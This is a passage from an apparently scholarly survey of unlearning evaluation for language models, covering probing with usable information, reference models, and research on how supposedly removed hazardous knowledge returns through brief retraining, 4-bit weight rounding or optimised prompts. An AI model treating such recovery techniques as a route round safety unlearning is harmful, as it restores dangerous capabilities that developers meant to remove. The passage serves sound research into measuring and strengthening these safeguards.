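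Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, as part of a debate about grammar in which researchers were training probes to find out whether BERT, a 2018 language model, represented parts of speech. They assumed that BERT never produces the same hidden state for two different sentences. By the data processing inequality, its hidden states then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, so a perfect probe would teach us about English but nothing about BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar assumption for models that read from left to right, but BERT is not such a model.

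The researchers' own experiments show that actual probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In theory, BERT's hidden states can't contain less information about parts of speech than the word alone. But in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less from BERT than from fastText.

So a probe measures how easily a decoder can get at the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Their motivating case is an encrypted message, which is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of decoders, and let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that any of them gives to the true $Y$ after seeing $X$. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ be the same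 quantity for decoders that don't see $X$. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible decoder, this is mutual information again.

For example, let $X$ be two fair coin flips and let $Y$ be whether they match. The flips determine $Y$, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Its best prediction here is 50% for every pair, so the usable information is zero. If a layer computes whether the flips match and stores the result as a third number, the same kind of probe can read it off, and the usable information rises to one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information.

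This suits unlearning much better. Training on a fact teaches a model to turn a question into a hidden state from which a simple decoder can read the answer, and successful unlearning would remove that ability. The probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues roughly measure the information that a linear decoder can use at each layer. Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from a limited sample, provided the family of decoders isn't too flexible. The samples used for the probes are small, however. Splitting 100 news questions leaves 20 for testing, so each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

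### What a reference model would score

A probe can score high on a forgotten question even if the model retains nothing from the forget set. The question may give the answer away, the model may infer the answer from harmless general knowledge, or the probe may have learned something useful from its training questions. Only the part of the score that these don't explain would reflect knowledge left over from the forget set. A reference model offers a way to isolate that part, because a probe trained on it has the same advantages except the leftover knowledge.

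Reisizadeh and colleagues held back 20% of the questions for testing, so the probe can't have memorised the test answers. Memorisation was a concern because a copy of Llama 2 7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, far more than it needs to memorise 80 short answers. But related facts can still carry over. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and the researchers don't report keeping each author's questions on the same side of the split. A training answer that mentions an author's genre or birthplace could help with a test question about the same person.

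The probe's correct answer may also come from what Llama 2 had already learned about Elton John and David Furnish, rather than from a trace of the BBC article. The couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never been trained on the article might well answer that the stag party took place that year.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the probes with each unlearned model's own output and with the original model. They do not compare them with a reference model, which would settle this. They could have made a reference model for TOFU and for MUSE-News, where Lee and colleagues define success as matching a retrained model on every measure. For WMDP, a reference model would be much harder to obtain.

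Other studies suggest that the reference score can be high. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and a second copy on all but 5% of the questions. Given each question and the preceding tokens of the correct answer, the second copy predicted 61% of the tokens in answers it had never seen, presumably because many of them are ordinary grammar or repeat words from the question.

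They then took a hidden state from the fully trained model and substituted it for the reference model's own at the same layer and position. With this one substitution, the reference model predicted 100% of the tokens. This is expected at the last layer, where only the output step remains, but the substitution often worked at earlier layers too, at a depth that varied widely between tokens. The reference model's remaining layers had never learned these facts, so the missing 39% must have come from the substituted state. This is better evidence than a probe score, because nobody trained a decoder on the forgotten answers. However, Kim and colleagues took hidden states only from the fully trained model. Taking them from an unlearned model would show directly how much its hidden states still add to what the reference model can predict.

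Image classifiers have a high baseline as well. *Erased, but Not Gone* and *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, both from 2026, describe linear probes that recover a forgotten class of images from models that never output that class. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe recognised 98.2% of the forgotten class in the original network and 45.1% in a network retrained without that class, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* also found substantial recovery from the retrained network. A network trained without cats still learns about fur and ears from other animals, and a probe can use these features to pick out cats.

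The simplest correction is to subtract the reference model's score from the unlearned model's score, but this can miss information if the two models make different parts of the answer readable. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a remedy from the grammar debate. The method trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then subtracts the first probe's score from the second's. The baseline in the paper was the word without its context. For the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, plain subtraction gave 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the word itself, while conditional probing gave 0.20. With a reference model's hidden state as the baseline, the same method would measure what an unlearned model's hidden state adds to it.

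### The Information Difference Index

For image classifiers, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, had already built the comparison with a retrained network into their measure. Let $Y$ record whether an image belongs to the class to be forgotten, and let $Z_\ell$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$. With u, r and o for the unlearned, retrained and original networks, the Information Difference Index is

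$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{\,u};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\,r};Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z_\ell^{\,o};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\,r};Y)\right]}.$$

A score of 0 means that the hidden layers reveal as much about the forgotten class as the retrained network's, and a score of 1 means that they reveal as much as the original network's. A negative score means that they reveal less than the retrained network's, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

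The formula contains mutual information, but exact values would make the index useless. If all three networks kept the images distinct, every term would equal the full uncertainty about $Y$, and the index would be zero divided by zero. Jeon and colleagues instead estimate the mutual information. At each layer, they freeze the network up to that point, reset the later layers and train them to tell the forgotten class from the rest. This in effect measures usable information, with the later layers as the family of decoders. The family shrinks towards the end of the network, which may explain part of the decline that they observe from layer to layer and attribute to the information bottleneck.

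To show why such a measure is needed, they built a deliberately superficial method. They froze every layer of a network except the last and trained that layer to copy the original's scores, with the score for the forgotten class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds. The resulting network beat five published methods on a standard test of whether an attacker can recognise the training data, and its outputs were the second most similar to the retrained network's. But like the toy network with a blanking rule, it kept the original's earlier layers unchanged, so its index is exactly 1.

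Several published methods did little better on the index. The table shows averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | ImageNet, five classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for the forget set | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SALUN (random labels, only the most relevant weights change) | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.67 | 0.10 |
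| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB (imitates the original on the retain set, departs from it on the forget set) | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA (Jeon and colleagues' own method) | 0.01 | 0.04 |

All of these methods gave wrong answers for at least 89% of the forget set, and most did so for all of it. The index gives them different scores, but their ranking changes between datasets. SCRUB scores close to perfect on CIFAR-10 but only about halfway on ImageNet, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence about another.

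A simpler test agreed with the index on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues gave each network a fresh last layer and trained only that layer on 2% of the data, about 1,000 images. The retrained network then recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class, close to the 45% in *Erased, but Not Gone*. Networks unlearned with random labels or SALUN recognised more than 82%.

For a language model, the same index depends heavily on the missing reference model. Suppose probes recover 60% of the answers from the original model and 45% from the unlearned one. If they recovered 40% from a reference model, the index would be $(45-40)/(60-40) = 0.25$, and most of the removable knowledge would be gone. If they recovered 10%, it would be $(45-10)/(60-10) = 0.7$. The results of Reisizadeh and colleagues are compatible with either case.

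### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression or PARS. It trains probes on four layers to reproduce the forget set, then changes the model to make those probes fail. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the best probes against that model, and $\mathcal L_p$ for the probes' prediction error, summed over the set of layers $L_p$. PARS minimises

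$$\mathcal L_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal L_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set and $\mathcal L_r$ is ordinary training on the retain set. The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. This adds about two hours to the training time of plain NPO.

The table gives the results on MUSE-News. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, which is brief further training on part of the forget set.

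| Measure | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| The same after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Answers about forgotten articles | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| The same after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Answers about retained articles | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

PARS stands out only after relearning, when the model recovers noticeably less of the text. Compared with SAM, it reduces verbatim recall by 35% and correct answers by about 10%. The paper's text reports reductions of 61% and 19%, but the table doesn't support those figures.

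The claims about TOFU differ more from the paper's table. The text reports "perfect" forgetting, but the table gives a score of 13.0 on the forgotten questions, about half the original model's 26.7. The text also reports an 82.7% reduction in leaks when the model answers each question 64 times, but the table shows a 13% reduction, from 84.3 to 73.7. After relearning, PARS and plain NPO both score 20.4.

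PARS's result on a membership test, which measures how familiar a text looks to a model, may count against the method. It scored −104.6 on TOFU, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3 and −7 for the other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better. Lee and colleagues would compare the score with a retrained model's, and they warn that making a text abnormally unlikely can itself reveal that it was in the training data. The invertible face generator had the same weakness. A verbatim score of 0.0 on news articles is suspicious for a similar reason, since any fluent continuation shares some common words with the real one.

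PARS also trains only against linear probes at a few chosen layers. This reduces what such probes can use there, but a different decoder might still succeed. The adversarial term keeps rewarding the model for making the probes fail, even when they already do worse than they would on a reference model.

Kim and colleagues try more directly to match the reference model's behaviour. For each forgotten token, their method finds the earliest layer from which the model's output layer would consistently pick that token, and removes the part of the hidden state that points towards it. They compared the unlearned model with the reference on the 5% TOFU split, using a statistical test whose result is near 1 when the two are hard to tell apart. Their method scored 0.89, and RMU scored 0.14. When asked for the name of an invented geology author born in Karachi, the unlearned model gave the same wrong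 name as the reference model. However, they compared only outputs, and didn't train new probes on the hidden states that the method leaves behind.

Making a probe fail doesn't necessarily make a model forget. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model that had memorised seven passages. A probe could detect memorised text from one direction in the hidden states. Removing that direction at one layer cut the probe's signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal partly returned two layers later, and the model still recited the passages. The average probability the model gave to each token fell by at most 11%. The direction the probe used was largely separate from whatever the model used to recall the text.

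## Hazardous knowledge that returns after retraining or rounding the weights

In a relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model a little further and measure how much of the removed knowledge comes back. Unlike probing, this changes the model's weights. Such tests matter most for models that anyone can download, since anyone who has the weights can train them.

In the toy network with eight random codes, a relearning test can reveal whether someone hid the codes or erased them. Suppose someone hides codes 5 and 6 with a single rule that prints a blank for both questions, and we then train the network to give code 5 again. Training may weaken the rule and so bring back code 6 too, even though the training data didn't include it. If someone had erased both rows instead, training on code 5 would restore nothing about code 6, because the codes are independent.

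### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. They start from a definition. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0.$$

Their example is the year the World Health Organization began, which was 1948. If it had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After successful unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which year was correct.

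Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so researchers estimate it. They divide a set of independent facts into two groups, make the model unlearn both, retrain it on the first and test it on the second. Many earlier tests retrained the model on the test facts themselves or on closely related ones, so nobody could tell whether it had kept a correct answer or relearned it. In the new design, the retraining material doesn't contain the test answers, so a score well above chance is evidence that the weights still held them.

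The design requires facts that can't be inferred from one another. Deeb and Roger used dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, random birth years for invented people, and a reduced version of WMDP. They cut WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that share a template. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

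The three methods tested, mostly on Llama 3 8B, were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. The main comparison included only models whose accuracy on retained questions had fallen by at most 5%. On the dates, the exam questions and WMDP, retraining brought these models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released also regained most of its lost accuracy. Retraining still brought back many of the dates after harsher unlearning, in which RMU had reduced accuracy on retained questions to the level of guessing.

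The 88% figure slightly overstates recovery, because guessing earns 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned model scored 52.8% after retraining, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 79% of the original's margin over guessing. Deeb and Roger also picked the best of several retraining runs by its test score, which slightly raises the figures.

Two checks support the method. A model that had never learned the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test group after retraining on the others. Part of the small excess over 25% probably comes from picking the best run. The opposite check used a model that was certain to still contain the knowledge. Training taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, and unlearning changed only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Unlearning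 reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays in the usual way, by brief extra training, and then unlearned them, retraining recovered most of them after RMU but less than 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to what a model that was never taught them would score. Facts added by brief extra training may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in the main training run. TOFU teaches models about its fictitious authors this way, so success on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. An earlier version of the paper had reported that these birthdays came back too. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and some invented people turned out to appear twice with different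 birth years. Once Deeb and Roger fixed this, most of the recovery after the other two methods disappeared.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The model could still store each fact in a different place, so that uncovering some would leave the others hidden. The test also can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

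### Models that recover and models too damaged to recover

If a model doesn't regain what it lost, the unlearning may have worked, or it may have broken the model. To separate these cases, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if retraining restores the forgotten material and irreversible if it doesn't. They also call it catastrophic if unlearning destroyed performance on the retain set, and non-catastrophic otherwise.

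Most of the experiments removed abstracts of scientific papers and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. The table shows accuracy after 100 rounds of gradient ascent, and again after retraining on the forget set.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Small updates, after unlearning | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Small updates, after retraining | 80.8% | 65.2% |
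| Updates ten times larger, after unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Updates ten times larger, after retraining | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Both unlearned models looked ruined, but one recovered after retraining. Their hidden states already differed before retraining began. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average hidden state had moved along the two directions in which the original model's states vary most. The distance was about 10 for the model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't. After a single removal request, the damage was much milder, and retraining reversed most of it.

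Developers want irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which the target knowledge is permanently removed and everything else still works. Xu and colleagues found one apparent case, which they call "seemingly irreversible", using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The word "seemingly" is warranted because the retraining was gentler than in their main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

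Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for the same distinction in the weights and apply it to hazardous knowledge. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how badly the model predicts text $x$, and let $g_i(x)$ be the slope of $\ell(x)$ with respect to the weight $\theta_i$. Over a collection of $m$ texts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, they compute

$$F_i = \frac{g_i(x_1)^2 + \dots + g_i(x_m)^2}{m}.$$

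A large $F_i$ means that a small change to the weight would noticeably affect those predictions. $F_i$ is computed before and after unlearning for hazardous texts, for harmless texts on neighbouring subjects and for general text, and the change is expressed as a percentage.

In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the numbers by 7.1% for hazardous texts, 6.0% for harmless texts on biology and computer security, and 0.2% for general text. This made it slightly more selective than most other methods, although it affected the harmless biology and computer security texts almost as much as the hazardous ones. Gradient ascent changed the numbers by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3% respectively, so its largest effect was on general text, which it should have left alone.

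Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained eleven unlearned models on the same small sample of forget documents and tested them on WMDP.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Percentage points regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | Three methods | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change, mostly outside general text | RMU, NPO and three related methods | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Widespread damage | Gradient ascent and two others | 0.0 to 1.2 |

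The model treated with RMU regained 27.4 points on WMDP, probably everything it had lost. Gradient ascent had cut the original model's score by 55%, down to chance. If chance is 25%, the original model scored about 56%, so the 48% cut from RMU was about 27 points.

Gradient ascent left the model too damaged to answer questions on any subject, and its perplexity on general text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each token, rose about a thousandfold. This test alone would still rank gradient ascent among the most durable methods, so a relearning score should be reported with a test of general ability. The change in $F_i$ for hazardous texts also helped to predict how much a model would regain, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but this is limited evidence because it comes from eleven models at a single strength of retraining.

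### Why retraining works so quickly

A model's hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the direction $v_1$ in which they vary most, then the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The variance along $v_k$ is $\sigma_k^2$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variance, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

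Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked how hidden states move along each direction. With $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ for the states of the original, unlearned and retrained models, the share of the change that retraining reverses is

$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

If unlearning moves a state from 10 to 2 along some direction and retraining moves it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or 88%. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning moved the states mainly along the dominant directions, where recovery was often above 90%. Recovery was lower along the minor directions, where unlearning had moved the states much less.

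To explain this, they analyse a simplified model in which hidden states respond linearly to small changes in the weights. Training then moves the states fastest in the directions where the data vary most, and after $T$ steps of retraining

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100, another has a variance of 1, and $cT = 0.03$. Retraining has then reversed about 95% of the change along the first direction and 3% of the change along the second.

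This would explain why retraining on some facts brings back others. Many texts on a subject share the same dominant directions, so retraining that moves the states back for some facts also moves them back for the rest, just as weakening the blanking rule restores every code it blanked. The analysis assumes that the retraining data vary in the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is plausible when both cover the same subject.

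Xiao and colleagues' remedy, Minor Component Unlearning or MCU, removes the dominant part of each hidden state before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k,$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the average hidden state. The loss then acts on the minor directions, where retraining is slow. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split of the facts and combined it with two other methods. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts away from their original direction. CIR, which Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang published in 2025, removes dominant directions from the weight updates themselves. The table shows the biology questions from WMDP, on which the original model scored 64.0%, and the MMLU general exam, on which it scored 65.1%.

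| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 63.7% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

Adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking alone helped little, lowering the score after retraining by less than four points on both the biology and the cybersecurity questions. The best result, 26.4%, is close to guessing and barely lowered the MMLU score, but most of the improvement over MLP Breaking comes from CIR. That still fits the explanation, because CIR also steers unlearning away from the dominant directions.

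To test the explanation more directly, Xiao and colleagues also modified MLP Breaking with CIR to remove random directions instead of the same number of dominant ones. After retraining, the model scored 37.6% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 31.6% for MCU. On biology the scores were 29.7% and 26.4%, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of this size.

### The objection that tests teach the answers

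Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a relearning test may teach a model knowledge that is then mistaken for knowledge left over after unlearning. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, trained Phi-1.5 on some of them and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so it can't have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly.

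The training questions must therefore have contained something that helped the model answer the rest. Feng and colleagues call this a spurious correlation but don't identify it. It may be a pattern in how the questions were written, such as correct options tending to be more detailed than wrong ones. Whatever the cause, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still appear to retain some in a relearning test on these questions.

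They raise the same objection to attacks that don't change the weights but search for a prompt that makes the model give removed answers. In an earlier study by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, a 100-token prompt of this kind raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token carries about 15 bits, so the prompt can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers.

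This calculation shows only how much the prompt could hold. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so the search did not use most of the answers directly. Those answers could still have entered the prompt, because the search also rewards prompts that make the unlearned model's hidden states resemble those of the original model, which still has the knowledge.

To show that a prompt can carry knowledge between models, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers. They used seven questions to optimise a prompt on that model, then gave the same prompt to the ordinary version, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This fits their objection, but the prompt could also have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. Comparing this prompt with one optimised on the ordinary model would show how much of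 the gain came from the memorised answers.

They also object that the result depends on how the model has to answer. A tester can take the letter from A to D to which the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the full text of each option. After retraining, unlearned models regained nearly all their accuracy by the first measure but often not by the second, especially after NPO. Similarly, the optimised prompt produced 53.9% accuracy when the model chose letters, but only 26.3% when it wrote out its answers.

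These discrepancies don't show that the knowledge is gone. Unless the test supplied the relevant information, a model that reliably picks the right letter has it, even if it can't write the answer out. But someone trying to misuse a model needs written answers, so judging the danger by multiple-choice scores alone may overestimate it.

Feng and colleagues conclude from this that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They want researchers to state how much information a test may add and to report results in several answer formats.

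### Which relearning results survive the objection

Recovered knowledge is hardest to tell from new learning in Xu and colleagues' results, because they mostly retrained models on the forget set itself. Accuracy on that set often ended up higher than before unlearning, in one case 83.8% compared with 78.9%. They suggest that unlearning had improved the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the model was retrained on the same material used to test it. The comparison between the two models in their table is still valid, since both had the same retraining, but it shows which model could still learn rather than which had retained the knowledge.

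The TRIAGE result is stronger. Its retraining also used forget documents, but the three models that unlearning had barely changed gained at most 0.6 points from them, so the documents did little to improve WMDP scores in general. This is only a partial control, because those models already knew much of the material, and a model that had truly lost it might have learned more from the same documents.

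Deeb and Roger's result holds up best. The retraining data didn't contain the test answers, a model never taught the birthdays scored barely above chance on them, and the same kind of retraining didn't restore the birthdays after two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger had no never-taught model for the dates, exam questions or WMDP, so hints in the wording of those questions may have contributed to the recovery. But hints seem unlikely to explain the recovery of nearly all the lost accuracy on three very different sets of questions. A later section describes models trained on data without the hazardous material, and a model of that kind would settle the question.

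Even Feng and colleagues accept some of the evidence that unlearning is shallow. They cite another result from Łucki and colleagues, in which RMU lowered a model's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining on a handful of harmless examples from the retain set brought the score back to 62.4%, even though those examples couldn't have taught the model that much biology.

This objection does not apply to low scores after retraining. Retraining that teaches the model some of the answers makes unlearning look worse than it is, so the 26.4% for MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU may understate how well that combination worked. A low score can still overstate the unlearning if a different attack would have recovered more knowledge.

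### How rounding undoes a small change

Rounding the weights can bring knowledge back without further training, so the objection doesn't apply. Rounding uses only the weights left after unlearning, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the training data, and any answer that reappears must already have been in those weights. Some rounding methods also use a sample of ordinary text to choose their settings, but it needn't contain the removed facts.

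Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.37 to 0.36. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 discards this change because rounding is not injective, and both values become 0.4.

Quantization to $N$ bits typically works as follows. For a group of weights $w$,

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, then 4 bits give a step $\Delta$ of 0.8/8 = 0.1, as in the example. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two weights round to 0.36875 and 0.3625, so the change survives.

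Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this effect in detail, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tried to remove BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels from language models using gradient ascent and NPO, with and without extra terms to protect retained knowledge. With those terms, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case on the novels, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

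They attribute the knowledge's return after rounding to how little unlearning changes the weights. Researchers use small updates to avoid damaging the model. One standard benchmark uses a step size 30 times smaller than the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. The terms that protect retained knowledge limit the changes further. After rounding, the unlearned model is therefore close to the rounded original, which still has most of its knowledge.

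Rounding doesn't erase every small change, however. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.351 to 0.349, the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.3, a change 50 times larger. If the weights lie evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.01 pushes one weight in ten across a boundary. Each of those moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01. This arithmetic explains why most individual weights return to the original model's rounded values, but only experiments can show how much knowledge returns, and later ones have found much smaller recoveries.

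Larger updates should help more changes survive rounding, but they also do more damage to the model. To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues applied larger updates only to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This reduced how much knowledge returned, but the result depended heavily on the settings and the unlearned model was unstable. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates).

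### A method built to survive 4-bit rounding

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared typical unlearning updates with the steps of NF4, a common 4-bit format, and found that the updates were 47 to 828 times smaller. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, only about 0.1% to 2% of them would cross one.

Sadhu and colleagues argue that the need to protect retained knowledge forces updates to be this small. If unlearning may raise the loss on retained data by at most $\epsilon$, and it spreads its changes evenly over $n$ weights, each change can be no larger than about

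$$\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{n\bar F}},$$

where $\bar F$ is the average sensitivity of the retained data to those weights, the same kind of quantity that TRIAGE measures. With 8 billion weights, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\bar F$ around 1, the limit is about 0.0000022, or roughly 380 times smaller than a rounding step. Changing fewer weights raises the limit, but each change can reach a full step only if unlearning touches fewer than 0.001% of the weights.

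The method, MANSU, has three stages. It first identifies the ten feed-forward layers that contribute most to the hazardous answers and freezes everything else. It then trains those layers to forget, leaving alone the weights that matter most for retained data. Finally, it enlarges every change smaller than a rounding step to a full step. With steps of 0.1, the move from 0.37 to 0.36 would become a move to 0.27, which rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.4.

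MANSU changes about 3.2% of the weights, far more than the formula permits when each change is this large. The formula therefore predicts that the final stage will do enormous damage to retained knowledge. The measured damage was small, so either the formula or the value of $\bar F$ must lead to a large overestimate.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions. MMLU scores are for the model before rounding.

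| Method | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Rounding lowered MANSU's score on the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and did the same with a second model, Qwen-3-8B. The final stage seems to matter, since rounding lowered the biology score by 4.0 points with it and by only 0.8 without it.

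The advantage over older methods is less clear. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieved only half as much forgetting as MANSU, but their table shows drops of 32 and 33 points before rounding, and NPO's forgetting survived rounding too. They also write that gradient-based methods regain 6 to 7 points, but the largest gain in this experiment was 5. Both figures are far below the recovery that Zhang and colleagues found, although the two studies used different material and measures.

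MANSU also leaves much of the knowledge in place. A score of 39% is well above guessing, and Qwen-3-8B still scored 58.1% after unlearning and rounding, down from 80.3% originally.

Some changes to the weights can still be lost in rounding to NF4, although Sadhu and colleagues claim that all of them survive. NF4's steps are narrow near zero and wider elsewhere, and the final stage enlarges each change only to the size of the narrowest step. Where the steps are wider, a weight can move that far and still round to its old value. Their software also uses an approximate step size that may be off by up to a factor of ten.

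Sadhu and colleagues' main experiments test rounding but not retraining. Of the two, Xiao and colleagues tested only retraining, so neither method has yet been shown to withstand both.

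## Unlearning by forcing a network to discard information

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU change how a model responds to hazardous text, and researchers find out only afterwards how much knowledge is left. Other methods try to reduce the amount of information directly. One of the earliest reduces the information in the weights about the forget set. Several later ones reduce the information in the hidden states, which is easier but doesn't always remove knowledge from the weights.

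### Noise where it does the least damage

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, assume an attacker who has the weights and can compute anything from them. Let $w$ be the weights after training on all the data $D$, and let $S$ be a procedure that alters them, partly at random. For comparison, they take weights from training on the retain set $D_r$ alone and apply a procedure $S_0$ that makes no use of the forget set. They measure forgetting by

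$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only if they are identical. It serves the same purpose as the formal requirement with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but it averages over the possible weights. Golatkar and colleagues prove that this divergence, averaged over possible forget sets, is an upper limit on how much information about the forget set an attacker can extract from the altered weights.

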